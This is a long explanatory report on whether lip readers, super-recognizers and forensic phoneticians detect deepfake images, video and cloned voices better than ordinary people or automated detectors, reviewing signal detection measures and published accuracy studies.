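# Do lip readers, super-recognizers and forensic phoneticians detect synthetic media better than machines?

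## The fakes, the people tested and the meaning of "outperform"

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that artificial intelligence has generated or altered. A deepfake is a synthetic file that depicts a person. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) traces the word to 2017, when a Reddit user of that name shared such videos. Engineers have since built detectors, programs that score how likely a file is to be synthetic. People with unusual skills may also be able to detect fakes. Super-recognizers match and remember faces far better than most people, lip readers follow speech from the movement of the lips, and forensic phoneticians analyse recorded voices for the courts.

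Lip readers, super-recognizers and forensic phoneticians may well not notice when a face, a mouth or a voice is artificial, because they developed their skills on genuine people. For example, someone may be excellent at telling whose face is in a picture but unable to tell whether a camera took it.

### Kinds of fake

A fully generated face depicts no real person. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that was gradually added to real pictures, then generates a new picture from noise. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, note that adversarial training can leave statistical fingerprints specific to the generator. Visible errors include mismatched earrings and reflections that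 differ between the eyes. Generated faces also sometimes change identity from one image to the next, according to *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* (2026). A super-recognizer might be good at noticing such changes, but could not do so in a test that shows only one portrait per person.

A face-swap replaces one person's face with another's in existing footage and, according to *Why Fake?* (2026), preserves pose and expression. The software finds and aligns the face, generates the replacement, and blends it in. Gazis and colleagues link the alignment stage to warping and disturbed boundaries. Video adds a difficulty because facial geometry, lighting, and lip and eye movement must stay consistent from frame to frame.

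Lip-sync fakes mainly alter the mouth to match new audio. The rest of the face is genuine footage, so there are fewer places to look for faults. The mouth can reveal the fake if it moves unnaturally or out of sync with the speech.

Voices can be cloned by text-to-speech or voice conversion. Text-to-speech systems work out how to pronounce written words, predict their acoustic detail and turn the prediction into a waveform. Voice conversion takes a recording of a real speaker and changes the identity while keeping the words. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, links each stage of text-to-speech to particular errors. Poor text processing produces wrong words, such as "wed first" for "Wed 1st". A flawed acoustic model may let a regional accent change within an utterance, or produce the same sentence almost identically twice, which no human talker can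 do. Faults in waveform generation affect the whole signal, and King holds that every synthetic waveform contains telltale artefacts, whether or not anyone can hear them. The audible artefacts listed in *FakeMark* (2025) include skipped or repeated words, flat intonation and buzziness.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes weaknesses in synthetic speech that are closer to a phonetician's interests. Models that minimise average error tend towards the average speaker, so a cloned voice can sound human but lack the features that come from one person's vocal tract. Accents may slip on rare words. Few systems explicitly model creaky or breathy voice, or the way speakers lengthen the end of a phrase.

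Converted speech is a somewhat different problem. King writes that when a system needs to preserve the melody and rhythm of the source, it usually copies the length of each speech sound and shifts the pitch to the target speaker's range. Because the timing comes from a real person, an analyst listening for machine-like rhythm has less to detect, though traces of the source speaker's identity can remain.

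Altered identity photographs have a narrower purpose, to get past a passport office or a border check. A morph blends two people's faces into one picture. *Arc2Morph* (2026) describes the older method, in which software locates matching points on both faces, warps the faces together and blends their texture. If the morph gets into a passport, both people can travel on that passport. Ngan and Grother (2025) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that morphs typically have uneven skin and faults around the iris, nostrils, lips and eyebrows. Touching up the picture, then printing and scanning it, can remove these faults. Retouching is a milder alteration. It changes one person's features, such as eye colour or make-up, so there is no second identity to find.

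Every kind of fake may also go through smoothing, colour correction and compression before anybody sees it. Gazis and colleagues point out that these steps mask obvious marks and can introduce subtler ones, such as abnormal compression patterns. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates cues a person can perceive, such as shadows that do not match the lighting, from cues that only forensic or statistical techniques can extract. A detector can use both, but super-recognizers and lip readers work by eye and have only the perceptible ones. Forensic phoneticians are somewhere in between, because a spectrogram, which plots a sound's energy by frequency and time, shows detail the ear misses.

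### The specialists

A super-recognizer is a person who scores far above average on several standard tests of face recognition and face matching, though the exact cut-off varies between studies. The ability appears to be largely inherited and needs no training, so a police force can identify super-recognizers but probably cannot train people to become them. In the standard tests, people judge whether two photographs show the same person or whether a face appeared earlier, not whether a photograph is genuine. Forensic facial examiners, who learn to compare faces slowly and feature by feature, are a separate profession, and results for them may not apply to super-recognizers.

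Lip readers, or speechreaders, understand speech from visible movements of the mouth and face. Many are deaf and have built the skill through decades of daily use, though practice surely helps some people more than others. Much of lip reading is working out words from incomplete evidence. The sounds p, b and m all close both lips and look much alike, so the reader has to choose between them from context. Before seeing the data, one could reasonably guess that this habit of filling gaps leads lip readers to mentally correct the errors in a lip-sync fake, or that their practice makes a missing lip closure easier to notice.

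Forensic phoneticians are speech scientists who analyse recordings for legal cases, by ear and by acoustic measurement, usually to establish who is speaking and what that person said. An experiment has to specify whether it tests their trained hearing alone, as when they hear a clip once through headphones, or their full method, with an afternoon and analysis software. Trained hearing might matter, because King calls the best waveform regeneration "near-perfect" by the standard that non-expert listeners cannot perceive the difference, which leaves open what experts hear. But King's expert listeners are mostly developers of speech systems, who can often narrow an audible fault down to the component responsible, whereas a phonetician may know a great deal about human voices and rather little about synthesis.

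### Measuring detection

The hit rate is the share of fakes that an observer calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items called fake. Neither means much alone, since a person who calls everything fake has a hit rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, uses the two together to separate skill from bias. It assumes that each item gives the observer some impression of fakeness, that these impressions vary along a bell curve, and that the observer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a private cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from fakes and the average from real items, in standard deviations:

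d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 is chance. The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means a tendency to answer "real", a negative c a tendency to answer "fake".

Suppose an observer judges 100 fakes and 100 real photographs, and calls 41 of the fakes and 40 of the real ones fake. The hit rate is 41%, which looks worse than tossing a coin. But the observer was right about 41 fakes and 60 real photographs, or 101 items out of 200, for an accuracy of 50.5%. Since z(0.41) is −0.228 and z(0.40) is −0.253, d′ is about 0.03. The observer is guessing, with a mild lean towards "real". (The standard error of a d′ from 200 such answers is about 0.18, so 0.03 is indistinguishable from zero.) The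 same hit rate fits very different observers, depending on how they treat the real photographs:

| Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 65.5% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 41 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50.5% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 41 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40.5% | −0.48 | −0.01 |

Only the observer who calls 60 real photographs fake performs below chance. That person notices a real difference between the real and fake photographs but takes it as evidence for the wrong answer. The observer with 10 false alarms has useful skill but is very reluctant to say "fake". If an experiment includes only fakes, or its report gives only hit rates, readers cannot distinguish between these observers.

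Detectors usually produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a file counts as fake. AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without a cut-off. NIST defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a good AUC can still classify files poorly if its cut-off is in the wrong place. NIST cites a 2022 evaluation of image detectors on pictures from unfamiliar generators, in which AUC ranged from 52% to 91% but accuracy ranged only from 50% to 62%. Researchers can also calculate an AUC for people who rate their confidence on a scale, and Somoray and colleagues describe one team that did this to compare viewers with detectors.

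In a two-alternative forced choice, the participant sees one real and one fake item and picks the fake. A general lean towards "real" no longer matters, because one of the two must be fake. The task is also easier: in signal detection theory, an unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 gets about 69% right on single items and about 76% right on pairs. In an experiment on altered face images, Somoray and colleagues report that participants averaged 75.43% in forced choice and 69.92% when the images came in sequence. A gap of that size need not reflect any difference in skill. Under the same assumptions, the forced-choice score equals the AUC. A person who scores 76% on pairs has therefore done as well as a detector with an AUC of 0.76, but less well than a person who scores 76% on single items, whose d′ would be about 1.4.

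### Four claims in one word

Writers who say that specialists "outperform" may be comparing them with ordinary people, meaning participants who were not selected for perceptual skill or forensic training. A fair test gives both groups the same mixture of real and fake items, the same instructions and the same time, and compares their d′. Researchers should select the specialists on tests that contain no fakes, because choosing people who did well at the task could itself produce the advantage. Motivation is harder to equalise, since participants who know they were invited for their exceptional ability may try harder. A group that takes three times as long over each picture may also owe its advantage to the extra time.

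Specialists who do much better than the public may still do far worse than software, or may beat it only because the software was poor. The test has to give people and software the same files at the same compression, and the experimenters have to fix the detector's cut-off before they see the results. They also need to disclose whether the detector trained on output from the generators in the test, because detectors score higher on familiar material. Somoray and colleagues found eight studies that compared people with algorithms, but the algorithms differed between studies, so a result in which people win applies only to the program they were tested against. Averaging many people's answers also cancels some of their individual errors, so a panel of ten specialists beating a detector doesn't show that a single specialist would.

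A specialist who does worse than a detector can still add information if the two make different mistakes. If a detector has a d′ of 2, a specialist has a d′ of 1 and their errors are independent, the best weighted combination of their scores has a d′ of about 2.24. If the specialist misjudges the same files as the detector, there may be nothing to gain. Poor weighting can also make the pair worse than the detector alone, as when that detector and a specialist whose d′ is only 0.5 are given equal weight and the combined d′ falls to about 1.77. A fair test therefore compares the detector alone with the detector plus specialist, on items not used to choose the weights. It should also try the detector with an ordinary viewer and with another detector, because either may supply the same gain more cheaply. NIST uses the term "human-assisted detection" for arrangements in which people supplement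 automated tools. It notes that such methods presume people can detect synthetic content, and lists when and by how much they help as a matter for further research.

The most demanding claim is that specialists do any of this in working conditions. Laboratory tests often make half the items fake and tell participants to look for them. At work, fakes may be rare and nobody warns the specialists about them. An examiner who catches 80% of morphs and wrongly flags 10% of genuine photographs has a d′ of about 2.1. Among 10,000 passport applications that include 100 morphs, this examiner would flag 80 morphs and 990 genuine photographs, so roughly one flag in thirteen would be correct. Ngan and Grother therefore suggest that an agency which expects few morphs might set its software's threshold by how many false detections its reviewers can investigate in a day, and accept that it will miss some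 morphs.

The job is also different. After the software flags a picture, the officer in Ngan and Grother's procedures can inspect it for artefacts, read the file's metadata, compare scars, moles and ears with a live photograph, and ask the applicant to come in for a new one. A fair test of working performance needs realistic proportions of fakes, files in the condition they normally arrive in, generators that the specialists have not practised on, and the tools and time that the job allows. It also needs to record the final decision with and without the specialist, because a correct suspicion protects people only if it changes the decision.

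## How well ordinary viewers and listeners detect fakes

On average, ordinary people tell fakes from real items only slightly better than chance, if at all. But their results vary so much with the material and the question they are asked that no single percentage can serve as a baseline for specialists.

### Pooled results

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 137 results from 56 papers with a total of 86,155 participants. They included only papers that reported new empirical research on how well people detect high-quality deepfakes, and they also counted AI-written text as a deepfake.

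| Medium | Results pooled | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% |
| Images | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% |
| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% |
| All | 67 | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues concluded that people did not do significantly better than chance. The preprint, *As good as chance*, makes the stronger claim that performance is "consistently at chance level", which the audio figures don't support. The audio interval runs from 38% to 83%, so listeners could be doing worse than chance or be right five times in six. The papers averaged about 1,500 participants each, so that width probably comes mostly from differences among the eight audio results rather than from sampling error.

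Diel and colleagues also pooled odds ratios and got 0.64, which they convert into a 39% probability of detecting a deepfake (0.64 divided by 1.64). That is significantly below chance, yet the pooled d′ did not differ from chance. Both results can be true if people tend to answer "real", which lowers the hit rate without changing d′.

Somoray and colleagues reviewed 40 studies from 30 publications and chose not to pool the results because the studies measured such different things. Nineteen showed one item at a time and asked directly whether it was fake. Thirteen used rating scales, such as agreement from 1 to 7 with "I find the video authentic". Some did not mention the manipulation, asked viewers whether they had noticed anything in the video, and counted a detection only if the viewer brought it up. Others asked whether a politician had really said the words in the clip, which a well-informed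 viewer could answer without looking at the face. One team scored a correct answer by the participant's confidence, so a person who was always right but only 60% sure would get 0.60.

Average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43% in studies that asked participants directly about fakes, while detection rates in indirect studies ranged from 0% to 83.5%. Accuracy also depends on the type of fake. In one reviewed study, viewers correctly classified 91.3% of face-swaps but only 52.6% of lip-sync fakes.

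The direct results in this review are all higher than the pooled average of Diel and colleagues, perhaps because Somoray and colleagues left out faces that depict no real person, which seem to be especially hard to detect. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that participants did no better than chance on still faces, though they could detect fake videos. A specialist who scores 65% may therefore score well above the pooled average but still do worse than ordinary people who saw the same files.

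A little practice might also close some of the gap between specialists and the public. In the analysis by Diel and colleagues, strategies such as training with feedback, help from AI, and exaggerating the distortions in a fake raised pooled accuracy to 65.14%. Somoray and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers made no difference, and that written tips on what to look for mostly failed. Warning labels made viewers doubt authentic videos too. The training that worked gave people examples to practise on, feedback, or both.

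### Cloned voices

Mai, Bray and colleagues reported in *Warning* (2023) that listeners spotted 73% of speech deepfakes. That figure is now out of date, because the synthetic voices came from systems weaker than the commercial ones that followed. The experiment also used only one English and one Mandarin speaker.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In one experiment, 300 people listened to clips averaging about five seconds, half of them cloned, and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.7, a modest but real ability to tell the two apart, with little bias toward either answer. About a fifth of the participants did no better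 than chance on the clones.

Another 304 people, who were not told that some of the voices were artificial, listened to pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median participant answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, for 83% of pairs of a speaker and their clone, and for 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices. So listeners who have no reason to suspect a clone usually take it for the real speaker.

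Participants judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. Barrington and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by testing 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted clips and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The differences were not significant, and the unscripted clips still tended to be longer, so it remains unclear whether spontaneous speech helps listeners or whether they just benefit from hearing more speech.

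San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, tested 28 native speakers of Spanish and 26 of Japanese. Each person heard 80 clips of about ten seconds, half from audiobooks and half from celebrity interviews, in both languages. Every real clip had an ElevenLabs clone that spoke the same words, and the researchers chose the best of at least three attempts at each clone. Overall accuracy was 59.11%. The interviews show how much that average conceals (the d′ values here come from the group averages):

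| Listeners | Interviews | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | in Spanish | 71.1% | 22.5% | 1.31 |
| Spanish | in Japanese | 48.9% | 34.5% | 0.37 |
| Japanese | in Japanese | 48.9% | 19.6% | 0.83 |
| Japanese | in Spanish | 38.9% | 40.4% | −0.04 |

Spanish and Japanese listeners each caught 48.9% of the fakes in Japanese, but the Japanese listeners raised far fewer false alarms and so had more than twice the sensitivity. They were guessing on the Spanish interviews. Native speakers did better wherever the groups differed significantly, but the difference was not significant in every condition. Eleven of the Spanish listeners had studied linguistics, but San Segundo and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy.

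Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found results closer to pure guessing in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Fifty British listeners heard 40 human voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones of them, each speaking one sentence. They judged 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones to be human. The mean d′ was 0.10, not significantly above zero, and a repeat with 50 other people gave 0.13. Voices that ElevenLabs had invented to fit a given age, gender and accent were much easier to detect than the clones, with a d′ of 1.30 in the first test.

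All three teams used ElevenLabs, so much of the difference in difficulty probably comes from how they prepared the clips. Lavan and colleagues used only read sentences and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both real and artificial recordings, which took away several cues that listeners rely on. A careful forger could do the same to a clone, but could not clean up the genuine recordings that people compare it with.

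Listeners' judgments of the same human recordings also depended on the other voices in the test. They called the recordings human 81% of the time when the other voices were invented, and 62% of the time when the others were clones. Lavan and colleagues suspect that convincing clones made people second-guess themselves. A false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on the quality of the fakes in the test, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between experiments.

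Findings on how ordinary listeners differ have been less consistent. Sun and colleagues describe a large game-based experiment in which native speakers had an advantage, older players were easier to fool, and experience in information technology didn't help. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of the listener's age or gender.

### Familiar voices

*Synthetic celebs fabricated family*, an article from CREST, a British centre for security research, argues that people who know a voice well should have an advantage in detecting fakes of it because they know how the real person sounds. One Spanish listener in the experiment by San Segundo and colleagues used such knowledge to reject a clone that spoke Castilian Spanish, because the real celebrity speaks Andalusian.

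Studies disagree on whether knowing a voice helps listeners detect a fake. San Segundo and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which accuracy stayed around 50% whether or not listeners knew the voice, and a 2021 experiment with a different cloning system in which it rose to about 80% for famous speakers. Their own data showed no significant effect. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), a separate report on the Spanish listeners, gives accuracies of 76.7% for voices that people said they knew and 73.9% for the rest. With 28 listeners and ten celebrities, that small difference doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Knowing a celebrity's voice from television is also different from knowing a family member's voice.

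For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adults who knew each other, then asked 47 of these adults and 47 strangers to rate the voices. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, while people who knew the speakers rated the clones lower or about the same. Familiar listeners evidently noticed a difference, but these trait ratings don't show how many people would have recognised a clone as a fake.

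Techdator's *Your voice can be faked so well that even family can't tell* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. It reports that researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Google DeepMind played clones of friends, relatives and colleagues to people who had known them for years, and that the best systems deceived listeners more than 70% of the time. The article attributes the experiment to *Nature Machine Intelligence* but gives no title, and its other details do not match any identifiable paper. It also omits how often listeners rejected genuine recordings. The 70% figure should not count as evidence unless the paper is found. It is not yet known whether relatives can recognise a good clone.

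### Generated faces that seem more real than photographs

Viewers sometimes do worse than chance with still images of faces, judging generated faces to be real more often than they do photographs of actual people. Psychologists call this AI hyperrealism. Lavan and colleagues cite several experiments that found it, including one from 2023 in which viewers judged only about half of the genuine photographs to be real.

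Hyperrealism means that viewers judge generated faces to be real more often than photographs, not just that they miss many fakes. If they accept 60% of generated faces and 50% of photographs as real, their d′ is about −0.25. Because that is below zero, they are noticing a difference between the two but misinterpreting it, perhaps because generated faces tend to look average. In principle, someone who learned to reverse that judgement would do better than chance.

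The effect depends on which pictures people see. Lavan and colleagues note that researchers in this field screen out generated faces with obvious rendering errors, as someone trying to deceive people would. The finding therefore applies to screened images, and an unscreened set would presumably include some fakes that are easy to spot.

The evidence on voices conflicts. Lavan and colleagues looked for hyperrealism and did not find it overall, though listeners rated a few individual clones as more real than the people they copied. *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* reports that listeners rated clones as more humanlike than the source voices across three cloning systems. The results may differ partly because the systems differed and partly because the listeners were asked different questions, since a smooth, warm voice could seem very humanlike without seeming like a genuine recording.

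Skill at detecting fake faces also seems largely separate from skill at detecting fake voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had the same participants classify both. People performed above chance on each, but the ability did not generalise from one to the other, so expertise with faces is no reason to expect skill at detecting cloned voices.

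### Confidence and reported cues

People tend to overrate their ability to detect fakes. The title of a 2021 video experiment included by Somoray and colleagues states that people "cannot detect deepfakes but think they can". Participants averaged 57.6%. Neither money nor a warning about the dangers of deepfakes improved their scores, so lack of effort was probably not the main problem.

Confidence is still some guide to accuracy. In the experiment by San Segundo and colleagues, when Spanish listeners were completely sure of an answer, its odds of being right were about 4.4 times those of an answer given with no confidence. For Japanese listeners the ratio was about 1.8. However, López-Jareño and colleagues found no clear relation between confidence and accuracy when Spanish listeners judged clips in Japanese. People can be overconfident overall and still know which of their answers are less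 reliable, but this ability seems to weaken on unfamiliar material.

When asked what they listen for, people mostly mention intonation, timing and bodily sounds such as breathing. Spanish listeners in the same experiment mentioned intonation 130 times, pauses 66 times and speed 53 times. Japanese listeners most often named inflection, intonation and fluency, followed by the general way of speaking, tone and breathing. Both groups took laughter and hesitation as signs that a speaker was human. Participants in the study by Barrington and colleagues also cited inflection most, along with accent.

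The reasons listeners give for their judgments are a poor guide to what works. According to San Segundo and colleagues, participants in the 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues gave much the same reasons for wrong answers as for right ones. Barrington and colleagues counted 79 mentions of background noise, but found that the amount of noise in a clip had no significant effect on performance. However, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, and they contained audible noise, mouth clicks and several "ums". Such sounds may convince listeners that a voice is human without making clones easier to detect.

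Somoray and colleagues report that unnatural lip movements, and speech that doesn't match the mouth, often reveal that a video is fake. But poor lighting or odd framing can lead viewers to mistake an authentic video for a fake.

In the experiment by San Segundo and colleagues, five Spanish listeners mentioned particular consonants or how the speaker articulated them, such as an *s* that sounded too strong for the celebrity in question. Of their 13 answers, 11 were correct. That is too few answers to show that attention to consonants helps, and the better listeners may simply have been the ones who noticed them.

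## Automated detectors and ordinary people on the same material

In studies that tested software and ordinary people on the same kind of material, the software was up to 48 percentage points more accurate in some, and the people were up to 25 points more accurate in others. Much of that range comes from how closely the test resembled the detectors' training data.

### How detectors work

Most detectors are neural networks. Developers give the network files labelled real or fake, and training adjusts its weights so that the fakes get higher scores. Because nobody specifies what a fake looks like, the network responds to whatever separates the two sets of files, which may have little to do with forgery.

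According to *LITE* (2026), early deepfake detectors relied on cues that engineers chose by hand, such as blinking patterns and warping around the face. As generators improved, developers turned to convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over a picture and combine the responses, layer by layer, into a single score. The filters can respond to blending edges or skin textures too faint for a viewer to notice. Vision transformers, a later design, relate distant patches of the picture, so in principle they can detect inconsistent lighting between the two sides of a face.

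Some image detectors analyse frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness across a cheek to differences between neighbouring pixels. Many generators make a small image first and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint regular pattern that shows up as too much or too little energy at certain frequencies. A fairly simple classifier can then separate real images from fake ones by how their energy is spread across frequencies.

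The easiest way to check a video is to score individual frames and average the scores, but this misses faults that appear only between frames, such as a flickering jaw line. Temporal detectors therefore process a sequence of frames together, and some compare mouth movements with the soundtrack. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also describes detectors that measure biological features, including blinking, head position and signs of a pulse in the face. Such detectors are 50% to 96% accurate and need high-resolution footage, which a reposted clip may not provide.

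Voice detectors convert a few seconds of sound into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar sounds. Some networks learn the embedding from the waveform or from a spectrogram. Others start with a large model that has learned the patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings, then add a small classifier that separates human from synthetic speech. The embedding can include details that no listener hears, but even the developers often can't tell which details a particular score depends on.

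### Why they fail on unfamiliar material

Training fits a detector to whatever differences separate the real files from the fake ones in its training data. Suppose developers took all their real videos from YouTube and saved all their in-house fakes with one video encoder. A network could score almost perfectly by recognising the encoder. It would then miss fakes saved with other software and flag genuine videos saved with the same encoder. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress on standard tests to shortcut learning.

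Even a detector that has learned real traces of forgery can perform poorly on videos from new generators, because they leave different traces. *DF26* (2026) tested two temporal detectors that had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.92 on an established set of celebrity deepfakes. Their AUCs were 0.50 and 0.63 on videos from generators they had not trained on.

*LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports a similar failure in twelve image detectors. The researchers first reproduced published results on older fakes to check that they had set up the software correctly. On 10,000 recent pictures, the detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.62. When the cut-off was set so that each detector flagged 5% of the real pictures, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. When it was set to flag 1% of the real pictures, the best detector caught 3.8% of the fakes.

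Five of those twelve detectors were reliably below 0.5, so they tended to score real pictures as more fake than the fakes. The same thing happened in the 2023 speech experiment reported in *Warning*. Detectors trained on matching recordings had a perfect AUC of 1.00, listeners had about 0.75, and detectors trained on different recordings had 0.25. Reversing the answers of this last group would bring them about level with the listeners, but a user would need labelled examples of the new material to know to reverse them.

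Video compression removes many of the traces that detectors use, because encoders save space by discarding fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) put 10,000 real and fake videos through processing that imitates repeated reposting on social media. One of the two leading detectors relied on low-level frequencies, and the other on statistics of change over time. Most of the detectors built on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, tended to label videos "real" and missed most of the fakes.

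### Tests on fakes in circulation

The fakes researchers make for experiments may be a poor sample of what people encounter online. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service, let journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public submit suspicious files. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turned files from 2024 into a test with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Because users often submitted files they could not easily judge, both the real and the fake items are probably harder to judge than average.

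Chandra and colleagues ran three standard open-source detectors for each medium and 22 commercial ones whose makers had not seen the test data. They also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The table gives the AUCs.

| Medium | Open-source, on their original tests | Open-source, on the 2024 files | Open-source, after retraining | Best commercial |
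|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

In the abstract, the average fall in AUC is 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the detailed video results give a fall closer to 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because an AUC of 0.5 is chance. A detector that drops from 1.0 to 0.5 has lost 50% of its AUC but is now no better than guessing.

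Retraining greatly improved the audio detectors and some of the video detectors. The best retrained detectors in both media came close to the best commercial products, so Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from better training data. The best commercial image detector was almost always right when it flagged a picture, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Background music, which anyone can add to a clip, lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18% and made them miss many more fakes. Video detectors did 31% worse when only some of the faces in a video were fake. Before retraining, two of them were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models. Retraining cut that gap to about 5%, which suggests that these videos had been hard to classify mostly because they were unfamiliar.

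Chandra and colleagues did not test any forensic analysts, but they also conclude that no commercial detector matched the analysts' accuracy, which they put at 90% or better. They inferred that figure from a check of 10% of the labels, in which labellers disagreed less than 10% of the time. The labellers could look for original footage and read professional fact-checks, and they left out files whose status they couldn't establish. Two labellers could therefore agree because they had found the same fact-check, so their agreement doesn't measure how well people can detect a fake by examining it.

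Another problem is that the audio labels depended partly on the commercial detectors being tested. When sources did not settle whether a recording was fake, the team called it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. The commercial detectors' audio scores are therefore probably too high.

Detectors show the same weakness on newer collections. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) draws on more than 50,000 clips, some from TikTok and YouTube, and covers 26 forgery techniques. Current detectors did far worse on these clips than on FaceForensics++, an older standard collection on which they reach 99.6%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors, and an audit that found commercial tools fell short on real political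 deepfakes. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites work showing that small changes to an image, calculated to evade detection, can also defeat detectors that otherwise perform well.

### Direct comparisons

*Deepfake detection* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2020), an early experiment, tested ordinary viewers and two detectors on the same 120 videos. The detectors, which had been trained on other collections, performed poorly on fakes that people found very easy to spot.

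*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison, with 15,016 participants. The detector it tested had won the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with 2,116 teams, where it correctly classified 65% of the 4,000 held-out videos.

In the first experiment, visitors to a website saw a fake beside the original video and tried to pick the fake. Of the 882 people who judged at least ten pairs, 82% scored above the detector's 65%. The comparison was unfair to the detector, which was tested on different videos and judged them one at a time, a harder task than choosing from a pair.

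The second experiment used 50 single videos from the held-out set, half of them fake. The 304 paid participants were right 66% of the time and unpaid visitors 69%. The detector was right on 80% of the videos, considerably better than it did on the full set. Only 13% of the paid participants beat it. Most of its advantage came from the fakes. It caught 84% of them, while the paid participants caught 57%.

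The 80% accuracy figure understates how well the detector did. The published percentages imply that it labeled three fakes as real and gave seven other videos a score of exactly 50%, which counted as wrong. It never labeled a real video as fake, and its AUC was 0.957. Averaging everyone's answers to each video gave an AUC of 0.936, which is nearly as high.

Groh and colleagues also included fake videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin. The detector put the probability that they were fake at 2% and 8%, and most paid participants did better than the detector on these videos. Participants could consider whether these men would speak English or say such things. The detector may also have failed because it was trained on face-swaps, while these were lip-sync fakes. The result is evidence that context helps people detect fakes, but it is not strong evidence about how well they see visual flaws.

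People's accuracy fell by four to six percentage points when Groh and colleagues turned videos upside down, misaligned the halves of the face or covered the eyes. The detector's accuracy fell only for the upside-down videos. Ordinary viewers therefore seem to detect fakes partly through the perception they use for faces in general, which gives some reason to expect super-recognizers would do better.

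Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) found in *Unmasking Illusions* that software clearly outperformed people. They showed 110 people 20 real and 20 fake videos from FakeAVCeleb, a collection of celebrity clips, in two rounds. People's accuracy averaged 65.64%, while the five detectors each classified between 35 and 39 of the 40 videos correctly (87.5% to 97.5%). People improved from 63.30% in the first round to 67.98% in the second, but some of that improvement may be memory, because they had learned the correct answer after each video.

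All five detectors had trained on other clips from FakeAVCeleb, with different celebrities but the same forgery tools. One result hints that LipForensics, which analyses mouth movement and ignores sound, used a shortcut. Hashmi and colleagues point out that it cannot detect a cloned voice over genuine footage. Four of the 20 fakes were of this kind, yet it caught 19 of the 20, including at least three of those four. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because it flagged only two of the real videos. Perhaps the makers of the collection saved the real and fake files differently, and the detector picked up that difference.

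The University of Florida experiments by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues produced opposite results for pictures and video. In the picture experiment, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them generated by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. The students called 67% of the real faces real and 31% of the generated ones fake, for an accuracy of 49% and an AUC of 0.53. A convolutional network reached 97% accuracy and a frequency-based detector 79%.

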